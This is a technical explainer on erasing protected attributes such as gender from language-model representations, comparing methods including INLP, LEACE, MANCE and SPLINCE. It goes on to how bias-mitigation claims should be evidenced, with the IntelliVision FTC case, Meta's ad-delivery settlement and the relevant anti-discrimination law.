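A model that does not use an attribute today can start using it after retraining if the attribute is still in the representation. Erasure changes the representation so that a stated class of predictors can predict the attribute no better than the chance baseline. A formula can achieve this exactly for predictors that use only weighted sums. Current methods only come close when the class includes predictors of every form, and some loss of information is then unavoidable.

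### Deleting one direction after another

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method behind amnesic probing, deletes the direction that each new linear probe relies on, until new probes fail. If a probe's weights are w, each representation x becomes

x′ = x − [(w·x) / (w·w)] w,

and that probe then gives everyone the same score.

Repeating this step can delete far more than necessary. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The gender number is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the profession number is 1 for nurses and −1 for engineers. Half the people are women, 80% of the women are nurses, and 80% of the men are engineers. The first probe uses the gender number, so INLP deletes it. The second probe uses the profession number, which predicts gender correctly for 80% of people, so INLP deletes the rest of the representation.

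Belrose and colleagues got a similar result when they used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from BERT. After twenty rounds had deleted 360 of the model's 768 dimensions, a probe could still predict parts of speech better than chance. Their own method, LEACE, deleted 17 dimensions. The layer where the information seemed to matter most also depended on the method. Deletion hurt BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

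### Why equal averages defeat linear predictors

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, rests on a theorem. Linear predictors gain nothing from a representation exactly when every group has the same average representation. For an attribute A with two groups, coded 0 and 1, this is the same as requiring each number Xᵢ in the representation to have zero covariance with A, because

Cov(Xᵢ, A) = q(1 − q) × (average of Xᵢ in group 1 − average of Xᵢ in group 0),

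where q is the share of people in group 1.

The proof that equal averages are enough has three steps:

1. A linear predictor outputs b + w·x. Because this is a weighted sum, its average output over a group equals its output for the group's average representation.
2. The usual loss functions are convex, meaning that their graphs curve upwards. By a result called Jensen's inequality, a predictor's average loss within a group is at least the loss it would have if it gave everyone in the group its average output.
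3. If every group has the same average representation, μ, that average output is b + w·μ for all of them. The predictor therefore can't beat one that gives everyone the answer b + w·μ, and that is just a constant guess.

The converse is also true. If the averages differ, at least one Xᵢ has a nonzero covariance with A. Under the standard logarithmic loss, adding that Xᵢ to the best constant guess changes the loss at an initial rate of −Cov(Xᵢ, A) per unit of weight. A small enough weight with the right sign therefore gives a predictor with lower loss than the constant guess.

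### The LEACE formula

Multiplying every representation by a matrix M turns its covariances with the attribute, Σ, into MΣ. The result is linear erasure if and only if MΣ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, and LEACE uses the one that changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

- x is a person's representation and μ is the average over everyone.
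- W "whitens" the data, which means rescaling it so that every direction has the same spread and no two numbers are correlated.
- P keeps only the part of the whitened data that lies along directions that covary with the attribute. With two groups there is one such direction.
- W⁺ reverses the whitening.

The formula subtracts the part of x that is linearly related to the attribute. Whitening makes this change as small as possible. Each original number is a weighted sum of the whitened numbers, some of which covary with the attribute. To erase the attribute, LEACE must set the weights on those numbers to zero. Because the whitened numbers are uncorrelated, changing any other weight would only increase the squared distance, so LEACE leaves the other weights unchanged.

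In the nurses and engineers example, the formula sets the gender number to zero and subtracts 0.6 times the old gender number from the profession number.

| Person | Share of people | Before (gender, profession) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) |
| Male nurse | 10% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) |
| Female engineer | 10% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) |
| Male engineer | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) |

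The women's average is now 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and the men's is also zero. A linear classifier can still identify everyone's profession from the sign of the second number. The average squared change to the data is 1.36, compared with 1.53 for a right-angled projection that also equalizes the averages.

Unlike Karvonen and Marks's hiring edit, the LEACE formula always moves representations along the line between the two group averages. LEACE needs people's group labels to calculate W and P, but not to apply the formula to someone new. Its guarantee is exact only for the data used in the calculation, because the averages in any other sample will differ slightly.

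Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's representations of short biographies, after which linear probes predicted gender no better than chance. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often it predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the earlier reduction.

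A gap between women and men can remain within a profession even when their overall averages are equal. In the table, female nurses have a value of 0.4 and male nurses 1.6.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can also have the same average but different spreads. Suppose a representation is a single number that follows a bell curve centred on zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in Group 1 and 2 in Group 2. A linear probe trained in the standard way learns to ignore the number, so it is right 50% of the time. But values near zero are more common in Group 1. The two curves cross at about -1.36 and 1.36, so the best rule guesses Group 1 for values between those points and Group 2 for all others. It is right for about 83% of Group 1 and 50% of Group 2, or 66% overall. With ten such independent numbers, the best rule is right about 93% of the time, while linear probes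 are still at chance.

Even a simple cut-off can treat these groups differently. LEACE guarantees that a linear score has the same average in each group, but not that the same share of each group scores above a given level. A rule that invites everyone above 1.36 would invite 8.7% of Group 1 and 24.8% of Group 2. Ravfogel and colleagues proved a limit for two-category classifiers, but it doesn't rule this out because it assumes a stricter condition than equal averages, one that also covers predictors with a cut-off.

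With three categories, a classifier can apply the 66% rule itself. It can score each person as −x for "low", 1.36 for "middle" and x for "high", then choose the category with the highest score. Each score is linear, but the classifier chooses "middle" exactly when x is within 1.36 of zero, so its choice reveals the group as well as the nonlinear rule does. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that for some linearly protected representations, a classifier with enough categories can reveal almost everything about a two-group attribute. Earlier researchers had overlooked this kind of leak and assumed that a language model's linear final layer could not recover an attribute after linear erasure.

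These leaks are large in real models. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, erased gender and two other attributes from each of 13 language models. After LEACE, nonlinear probes still scored an average of 18.6 points above chance. When they also removed the two directions in which the groups' spreads differed most, the average fell to 8.9 points. Unequal spread therefore seems to account for about half of what LEACE missed, and more complicated patterns for the rest.

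### Measuring every kind of dependence

Erasing an attribute against all predictors requires the representation to be independent of it, which means no function of one can covary with any function of the other. Zero covariance between the representation and the attribute is not enough. In the unequal-spread example, x has no covariance with the group, but x² does, because its average is 1 in Group 1 and 4 in Group 2.

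The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) checks a very large family of smooth functions at once by comparing pairs of people. For n people, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH).

K is a table of how similar each pair's representations are, on a scale that typically falls from 1 for identical representations towards 0 for distant ones. L is the same kind of table for the attribute, with 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. H subtracts averages, and the trace is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. For two groups of equal size, the formula reduces to

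¼ × (average similarity within groups − average similarity between groups).

In the earlier square, each group occupies two opposite corners and covariance is zero. If points at the same corner have a similarity of 1, points at neighbouring corners 0.5 and points at opposite corners 0.25, the average similarity is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 within groups and 0.5 between them. HSIC is therefore about 0.03 rather than zero, so it detects the pattern.

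With a suitable similarity scale, HSIC for a whole population is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. A low value is less informative because it can also result from shrinking the representation. If the square shrank until neighbouring corners had a similarity of 0.99, HSIC would fall to about 0.00001, but anyone could still read the group from the corner. A developer who uses HSIC must therefore control the scale of the representation.

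### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use HSIC to erase an attribute gradually. Earlier methods had transformed the representation in a way that made some nonlinear patterns linear, then erased those. This protects against linear predictors that use the same transformation, but another nonlinear predictor may still succeed. Obliviator instead repeats two steps:

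1. Train an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute, while keeping the HSIC high between its output and the information worth preserving. This information includes the original representation, the previous round's output and, if available, the labels for the model's real task.
2. Find functions of the new output that align with the useful information but have no covariance with the attribute. Use their values as the input to the next round.

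The second step makes useful information easier for the next encoder to preserve. After each round, the researchers train several nonlinear probes and record the highest score. This produces a curve showing how much task accuracy is lost with each further reduction in that score. Obliviator lowered the probes' scores to near the chance baseline on biographies and on two sets of tweets, while the best earlier methods left them 8 to 14 points above it.

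In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) search for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions as similar as possible. They describe nonlinear erasure as "largely an open problem".

### MANCE

Erasure can also damage information that nobody thought to protect. MANCE, which Avitan and colleagues introduced in July 2026, starts from the hypothesis that representations of real inputs occupy a small, structured part of the space of possible representations. If so, edits that stay within that part should do less damage. Each round has three steps:

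1. Use a nonlinear probe to find the direction in which changing a representation would change the predicted attribute fastest.
2. Find the most similar representations of real inputs, and keep only the part of that direction along which they vary.
3. Move the representation a short way, limited to a fixed fraction of the average distance to those neighbours.

MANCE trains a new probe every eight rounds because removing the most obvious signal can expose another. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the spread is most unequal.

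The team allowed each method to lower profession accuracy by up to 5 points while erasing gender. MANCE++ reduced a new probe's accuracy to within half a point of chance on 12 of the 13 language models, and Obliviator did so on none. Across all three attributes, MANCE++ stayed within the 5-point limit in 38 of 39 cases, and in those cases probe accuracy averaged 0.0 points above chance. A version with the same average step size but no restriction to nearby representations left accuracy 10 points above chance and stayed within the limit in only 32 cases, which is good evidence that the restriction helps.

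The figure of 0.0 is probably too favourable. For each case, Avitan and colleagues reported the round in which the probe's score on the test data came closest to chance, so the choice of round depended partly on luck in that data. They also measured leakage with one kind of small neural network, and results from adversarial training show that defeating one probe is weak evidence that others will fail. The team describes its scores as measurements under a fixed procedure, not guarantees.

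### An autoencoder that receives the attribute separately

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a simpler way to preserve everything except the attribute. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input into a code, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input from the code. In their version, the decoder also receives the person's attribute. It can therefore rebuild the original representation even if the code contains nothing about the attribute. Training minimizes

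average squared reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(code, attribute).

The first term rewards a code for keeping everything except the attribute, the second penalizes it for depending on the attribute, and the weight λ balances the two. The team rescales every code to the same length before calculating HSIC, so that training can't reduce the penalty by shrinking the codes. The code replaces the original representation in later tasks, and the method doesn't need labels for those tasks.

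Simai and colleagues prove a theorem about the ideal case. Suppose the original representation X is built from the attribute A and some other content U, that U is independent of A, and that X determines both. Suppose also that the code Z is exactly independent of A and that the decoder rebuilds X perfectly. Then

I(X; Z) = H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A) = H(X | A),

where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The subtracted term is zero because Z and A together determine X. No other code that is computed from X and independent of A could hold more information about X, so erasure has removed the attribute and nothing else.

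The theorem doesn't show that training produces such a code. It assumes that Z is independent of A, which alone guarantees protection against every predictor, and proves only that the other content survives. Simai and colleagues note that training uses a limited sample and may not meet either condition.

They tested the trained system with three kinds of probe besides the one in their main results. Each cell gives the probe's accuracy for the protected attribute, then for the task. The tweets' race labels are based on dialect.

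| Probe | Biographies: gender / profession | Tweets: race / mention of a user | Tweets: race / sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance baseline for the attribute | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network | 55.6% / 73.3% | 52.9% / 69.1% | 64.1% / 67.2% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% / 75.4% | 56.0% / 70.7% | 63.8% / 65.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% / 74.8% | 57.3% / 70.3% | 62.4% / 62.1% |

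The reduction on the biographies is very large. A probe on the untreated BERT representations identified gender more than 99% of the time, and after treatment the best of these three scored 3.1 points above the baseline. Profession accuracy fell from 80.5% to between 73.3% and 75.4%. In the main comparison, where probes identified gender about 56% of the time, profession accuracy was roughly 74% with the autoencoder. With Obliviator, it was about 61% when the method used profession labels and 56% when it did not. These comparisons use the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may be worse.

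Erasure was less complete on tweets. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the nearest-neighbour probe identified race 7 points more often than the baseline, while the neural network exceeded the baseline by less than 3. A developer using only the neural network would have missed more than half of the measured leak.

Simai and colleagues also tested directly whether the codes were independent of the race labels, by comparing the HSIC between them with the values they got after shuffling the labels. If the two were independent, about one test in 20 would find a dependence by chance. In samples of 1,000 tweets, none of 20 tests found a dependence. In samples of 5,000, 13 of 20 did for the mention task and 10 of 20 for the sentiment task. HSIC had fallen at least 67-fold, but the trained codes were not independent of race, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply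 to them.

### When useful information is entangled with the attribute

The theorem also assumes that the content worth keeping is independent of the attribute. If it isn't, no method can fully erase the attribute while keeping all of that content.

The example of the nurses and engineers shows how much erasing gender can reduce accuracy. If a representation is fully independent of gender, any predictions made from it satisfy demographic parity, so the bound that Parikh and colleagues cite applies. Since 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 60 percentage points, and no predictor that uses the representation can be right about more than 70% of people.

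Linear erasure avoided losing information about profession by leaving gender in place. After LEACE, the second number still identified everyone's profession, but it took four values, each belonging to only one combination of gender and profession, so a nonlinear probe could also identify everyone's gender from it. A linear method can therefore preserve other information because it leaves much of the protected attribute's signal in place.

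Simai and colleagues simulated data with three useful quantities and made the attribute depend more and more strongly on one of them. After erasure, probes for the attribute stayed near chance, and the two unrelated quantities could still be recovered almost perfectly. The quantity linked to the attribute became steadily harder to recover as the link grew stronger.

Akbari and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy from erasure reflects associations a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link in the real world. They found that when Obliviator had the profession labels, it could erase gender from DeepSeek's representations of biographies with only a mild loss of profession accuracy, but the loss was greater with BERT's. Much of the loss therefore depends on the model. The 70% limit in the example, however, comes from who holds which job, so a better model couldn't raise it.

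They also found that erasure hurt performance more when they skewed the data, for example by making 80% of happy tweets African American English and 80% of sad tweets standard English. They attribute this to a biased estimate of dependence. But the proportions are the same as in the nursing example, so if the test data had the same skew, some of the loss was unavoidable.

### Deliberately preserving the task

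Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address a narrower problem. LEACE makes the smallest change to the representation as a whole, which may not be the change that does least harm to a particular task. Their method, SPLINCE, adds a second condition. If Σ_A contains the representation's covariances with the attribute and Σ_Y its covariances with the task label, the matrix M must satisfy

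MΣ_A = 0 and MΣ_Y = Σ_Y.

Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the representation least.

In the nursing example, the original gender and profession numbers have covariances of 0.6 and 1 with profession. LEACE changes these covariances to 0 and 0.64. SPLINCE restores them to 0.6 and 1 by turning a LEACE result of (0, v) into approximately (0.94v, 1.56v). This adds no information, since both numbers are multiples of v. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions with either method. The predictions can differ if training includes such a penalty, or if the next layer was trained on the original representation and stays fixed.

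They tested the second situation on Llama language models, measuring how likely each model was to continue a sentence about a worker with "he" instead of "she". They wanted to remove the influence of stereotypes, such as the idea that plumbers are male, but keep the influence of factual cues, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows the number by which the odds of "he" were multiplied for each one-point rise in the score for each type of cue. A value of 1 means the cue had no effect.

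| Model | Version | Stereotypical cue | Factual cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the original stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect, but exaggerated it in one model and lost part of it in the other, so preserving covariance did not preserve behaviour exactly. SPLINCE also sometimes failed when applied to middle layers. Holstege and colleagues claim only linear erasure, and in the nursing example a nonlinear probe could still identify everyone's gender after SPLINCE.

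### What erasure at one layer leaves untouched

All these methods act on a particular representation. If a developer erases gender from the output of a model's last layer, the input text still contains it, and every earlier layer may too. Obliviator and the autoencoder can produce lists of a different length from the original representation, and the rest of the model can't take such lists as input unless it is modified. The model still computes the original list before the eraser runs, so an application that reads the original still has access to the attribute.

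Later layers can partly undo an erasure made at an earlier layer. Simai and colleagues found that they did so by drawing on tokens that the edit had not changed.

Belrose and colleagues tried erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They calculated and applied the LEACE formula for the first layer, passed the edited representations to the next layer, and repeated this through the last layer. Calculating all the formulas from the unedited model may not work, because each edit changes what the later layers receive.

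Scrubbing badly damaged the models' ability to predict text. The error of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. The error of Pythia 6.9B rose from 0.64 to 3.57, worse than the 2.66 from guessing by word frequencies alone. Parts of speech are basic to language, so erasing gender might do much less damage, but the experiment did not test that. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained under such edits would learn to store a protected attribute in a nonlinear form, which LEACE would not remove.

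Some edits can be reversed, which can recover much of the attribute's signal. Simai and colleagues tested an edit that gives the representations of toxic and non-toxic prompts the same average and spread. New probes identified toxicity 71.3% of the time after the edit. When the researchers reversed the edit's formula, that rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for untreated representations. LEACE can't be reversed this way because it discards a direction completely, so many different inputs give the same result.

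Erasure also doesn't change copies made earlier. A company may have stored the original representations in a search index, a backup or a data set it shared with a partner. Even if it replaces every copy, anyone who has the original documents and model can compute the representations again.

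## Stating a bias-mitigation claim and the evidence it needs

Erasing a protected attribute at one layer can leave it in other parts of the system, so "we removed it" is too vague a claim to test. The table lists six claims that are more specific and the minimum evidence needed to support each.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What this does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute is not an input | A complete list of what the deployed model receives, including free text and data from other systems | That no proxy reveals the attribute, or that groups have equal outcomes |
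| The outcome gap is smaller | Each group's rates under the old and new models, on the same people, with an interval for the change | That the remaining gap is small, or that other kinds of gap have shrunk |
| No influence above a stated size | An equivalence test on matched pairs, with the margin chosen beforehand | That untested cues have as little influence, or that groups have equal outcomes |
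| Not linearly recoverable | Linear erasure at a named layer, and fresh linear probes that score no better than chance on new people, within a stated interval | That nonlinear probes, or a final layer with many categories, can't recover the attribute |
| Not recoverable by the probes tried | Several kinds of fresh probe that find the attribute in the untreated model but score near chance on the treated one | That every other probe would fail, or that nobody is fully exposed |
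| Independent of the attribute | A proof whose assumptions hold for the stated population | That error rates are equal, or that independence holds in another population |

Only a proof can support the last claim, because finding no dependence in a sample doesn't rule it out. Simai and colleagues, for example, detected a remaining dependence on race only in their larger samples. Proofs are possible for simple constructions, such as ranking people within their own group. Developers can rarely provide one for a trained network, so they should expect to make one of the weaker claims.

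### What to record with the claim

A result can change with the model version, the prompt or the people in the test. A developer should therefore publish or keep a dated record of these details:

1. How the developer defined the attribute and obtained the labels. Applicants' own answers and guesses from first names can put different people in each group.
2. Which part of the system the test covered, such as the inputs, the final decisions, or a particular layer and token. Liu and colleagues' probes scored at chance on a prompt's last token but could still recover race from the average of all its tokens.
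3. Which population the results describe, how the developer chose the sample, and how many people it left out because their group was unknown.
4. The model version, the full prompt, and any settings or cut-off that affect the decision. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, adding a company description to the prompt was enough to reopen a gap.
5. The baseline. For a reduction, this is the untreated model's result on the same cases. For a probe, it is the chance baseline as well.
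6. The confidence interval, and the number of independent people or cases behind it.
7. The strongest probe tried. A developer who trains 20 probes and reports only one that failed has hidden the relevant result. The developer should pick the strongest probe on one set of people and score it on another, because the highest of 20 scores is partly luck.
8. What will trigger a retest. Retraining, a new prompt, a new use and a different population should all be on the list.

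### IntelliVision's "zero bias"

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for home security systems and advertised it as having "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had no evidence for this claim. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants of those images, although the company claimed to have used millions of faces.

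Even a company with good test results would struggle to support a claim of zero bias. Facial recognition software can accept a stranger as the owner of a house, or it can reject the owner. Zero bias would mean that both error rates were exactly equal in every group, and no sample can show that. If 3,000 women try to open their own doors and the software fails for none of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. (When a test of n cases finds no failures, the upper end of the 95% range is roughly 3/n.)

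IntelliVision's problem was more basic, because published results contradicted its claim. According to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, NIST, the US standards agency, tested the software and found that its match rates varied between demographic groups.

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* dates the final order to January 8, 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* prohibits the company from misrepresenting how its software performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. This includes claims about "reducing or eliminating" such differences, so overstating a reduction would violate the order, as would falsely claiming removal.

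IntelliVision may describe its software as accurate, effective or unbiased only if it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support the statement. Qualified people must run the tests objectively, using methods experts generally accept as reliable. The company must document the dates, methods and results, along with any demographic information it collected about the test images. It must record the number of images and the number of different people in them, so it cannot present many variants of one face as many faces. It must also keep any information that contradicts the results.

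The order sets no limit on how biased the software may be, so under it IntelliVision could sell a product with a large gap between groups as long as it described the product truthfully. The order applies only to IntelliVision, but the FTC brought the case under ordinary rules against deceptive advertising, which also cover other AI developers.

### Meta's promise of a bounded reduction

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other attributes, both by design and in its effects. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

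The system compares two groups of people. The eligible audience consists of the users who match the advertiser's targeting choices, and the actual audience consists of those who see the advertisement. Once an advertisement has run for a while, the system estimates the make-up of its actual audience. It then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users, to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one. Meta calls the remaining mismatch "variance", although it is not the usual statistical quantity of that name:

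variance = ½ × Σ |group's eligible share − group's delivered share|.

The sum runs over all groups. Both shares are based on impressions, and an impression is one instance of a user seeing an advertisement. The eligible share comes from all the advertisements that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men receive 40% of an advertisement's impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%.

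In January 2023 the Justice Department announced targets for how many housing advertisements had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the department approved, checked the results every four months. The table compares the targets with the results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). It covers advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions.

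| Attribute | Variance limit | Target share of advertisements within the limit | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four targets for the wider set of advertisements with at least 300 impressions. These results support a claim of bounded reduction, but the bounds are loose. For estimated race, 14.5% of the larger advertisements exceeded the 10% limit, and the targets don't restrict how far an advertisement can exceed it. When announcing the targets, a senior Justice Department official described a system that "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery of advertisements", a far stronger claim than the targets support.

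A variance of 10% can also correspond to a large relative difference. If men and women have equal eligible shares, men can receive 60% of the impressions and women 40%, a ratio of 0.67. The relative difference can be larger for a small group. If a group's eligible share is 12% and it receives 2% of the impressions, the variance is still 10%, but the group has lost five-sixths of its share.

Guidehouse reproduced Meta's figures exactly, but it used totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement. It also ran the calculation on artificial data to look for errors in the method. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery* that a reviewer who runs no test advertisements can do little to check whether the totals are correct.

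Imana and colleagues paid for 36 pairs of test advertisements. The two advertisements in each pair were identical except that one was labelled as housing, which switches the system on. All 18 pairs that measured race had a variance above 10% with the system off and below 10% with it on. For example, Black users received 60–65% of the impressions for a hair product with the system off, and 43–44% with it on.

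The team could not see the eligible shares, so it estimated them by averaging the results of the advertisements that used the system. This almost guarantees that those advertisements look close to the target. But it can't explain why the system moved the audience for the hair product so far, so the reduction is probably real.

With Meta's system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. When Imana and colleagues split the budget between groups instead, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than the system did.

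Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, reported that Meta had extended the system to employment and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require. But when Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as employment or credit, Black users still received 55–60% of the impressions and the variance stayed above 10%. They tested only one advertisement in this way, on three audiences, but the result suggests that a finding about housing may not apply elsewhere.

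The settlement's measure, the balance of impressions, also differs slightly from access to housing advertisements. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, gives the example of an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Its impressions are balanced between men and women, but it has reached 100 times as many men. The system also does not account for disability, national origin or combinations of attributes, such as being a Black woman.

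Another weakness is that an advertisement with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards the targets as one with a million. Using data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that a platform could exempt 79% of all impressions by leaving out the largest 19% of advertisements, which the race target allows. They don't report that Meta did this. Critics could find these weaknesses because Meta and the department had published the formula, the targets and the results, whereas IntelliVision's claim contained nothing comparable to check.

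Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, and official pages contain little information about what happened afterward. The Justice Department's page on the case lists no review after December 2024, and Meta's page about the system has no update after December 2023. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for advertisers updated in May 2026, still prohibits targeting housing advertisements by gender or zip code, but it doesn't mention the system. Therefore, although the 2024 results are good evidence for that year, they are weak evidence of how Meta delivers housing advertisements now.

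### What the law requires

Neither case depended on whether the software contained information about race or gender. The case against IntelliVision was about whether an advertisement was true. Discrimination law is generally about how organizations treat people and the effects of their practices.

US law recognizes two main forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that appears neutral but disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. Under Title VII, an employer whose practice has a disparate impact must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer can still lose if it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

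None of this requires erasure, and an employer may lawfully use a model that encodes gender if its treatment of applicants and the effects of its decisions are lawful. Erasure isn't a complete defence either. Even after linear erasure, or after several probes have failed to detect the attribute, selection rates can still differ enough to support a discrimination claim. Exact independence would equalize the rates for one attribute in one population, but the employer could still face a claim over a different attribute or over the method used to achieve independence.

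The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to the practice of ranking test-takers within their own racial group. The earlier example of full independence also ranked people within their group, so an employer who applied that method to a hiring test would probably break the law. LEACE is less like the banned practice because it can edit an applicant's representation without using their group.

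Federal agencies have retreated from enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to make this enforcement a low priority, and the Justice Department continued that policy in June 2026 by rejecting the four-fifths guidelines. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general responded in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law passed by Congress. The attorneys general oppose the administration's policy, and their guidance creates no new obligations. But Title VII has not changed, so a developer would be unwise to treat the federal retreat as permission to ignore outcome gaps.

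Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions needs an independent bias audit from within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no maximum gap, so a claim that a tool "passed" the audit means only that the audit was done. Combining different jobs in one audit can also hide a gap, as Bommasani and colleagues warned.

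The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats many hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk. It requires providers of these systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, but it doesn't require them to make a protected attribute unrecoverable.

Article 10(5) of the Act instead lets these providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with other organizations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not in the EU's special categories of sensitive data, so a test for gender bias falls under ordinary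 data-protection rules.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to more systems and postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. A provider should therefore check the version in force before relying on the original text.

### Why testing usually needs the attribute

A developer who has deleted gender from a model usually still needs to know people's gender to test the result. Without it, nobody can calculate separate selection rates for women and men, or train or score a probe. The exceptions are a list of the model's inputs, which requires no personal data, and a matched-pair test, in which the researcher inserts the gender cue.

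Asking people is the most direct way to get labels, but many don't answer, as Bommasani and colleagues found with race. If those who answer differ from those who don't, the measured gap may not match the real one.

Meta keeps no record of users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and locations using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. In a simplified version with two groups, suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. Suppose also that a randomly chosen Black person is five times as likely as a randomly chosen white person to live in a particular area. For someone with that surname in that area, the odds of being Black are

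(0.3 × 5) : (0.7 × 1) = 1.5 : 0.7,

which is a probability of about 68%. Under a 50% threshold, everyone with this surname in this area counts as Black, and the label is wrong for about a third of them. Guidehouse found that the choice of threshold affected the variance figures on its artificial data.

Wrong group labels can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a lender approves 50% of Group A and 40% of Group B, the groups are the same size, and 20% of the labels in each group are wrong at random. The people labelled A then have an approval rate of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40%, or 48%, and those labelled B have a rate of 42%. The measured gap is 6 points, although the true gap is 10. If the errors are related to the decisions, the measured gap could be too large instead. Labels based on where people live may have this problem, because location can also affect the decision.

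One objection to the test is privacy, since it requires collecting the facts that people may most want to keep from an employer or lender. Someone could leak the data, and the organization could use it to discriminate. The organization could estimate the attribute instead of asking for it, but it would then be guessing the race of people who never agreed to disclose it.

Developers can reduce these risks, but the protection often makes the test less accurate. Meta adds random noise to its totals for each estimated racial group, which makes it harder to infer facts about any individual. Guidehouse reported that the noise can change the results and that the measurements leave out some impressions because the audience was too small for the privacy method, but it concluded that neither problem affected Meta's compliance in 2024.

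A company can also keep the labels in a separate system that its hiring staff can't open, give an outside auditor access, and delete them on a fixed date. This limits the damage from a leak or misuse, but people still have to trust the company to do it. Collecting no labels avoids that problem, but the company then can't say whether its mitigation worked. It can honestly make claims only about the model's inputs and the cues in its matched-pair tests.

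### Rewriting "we removed gender from our screening model"

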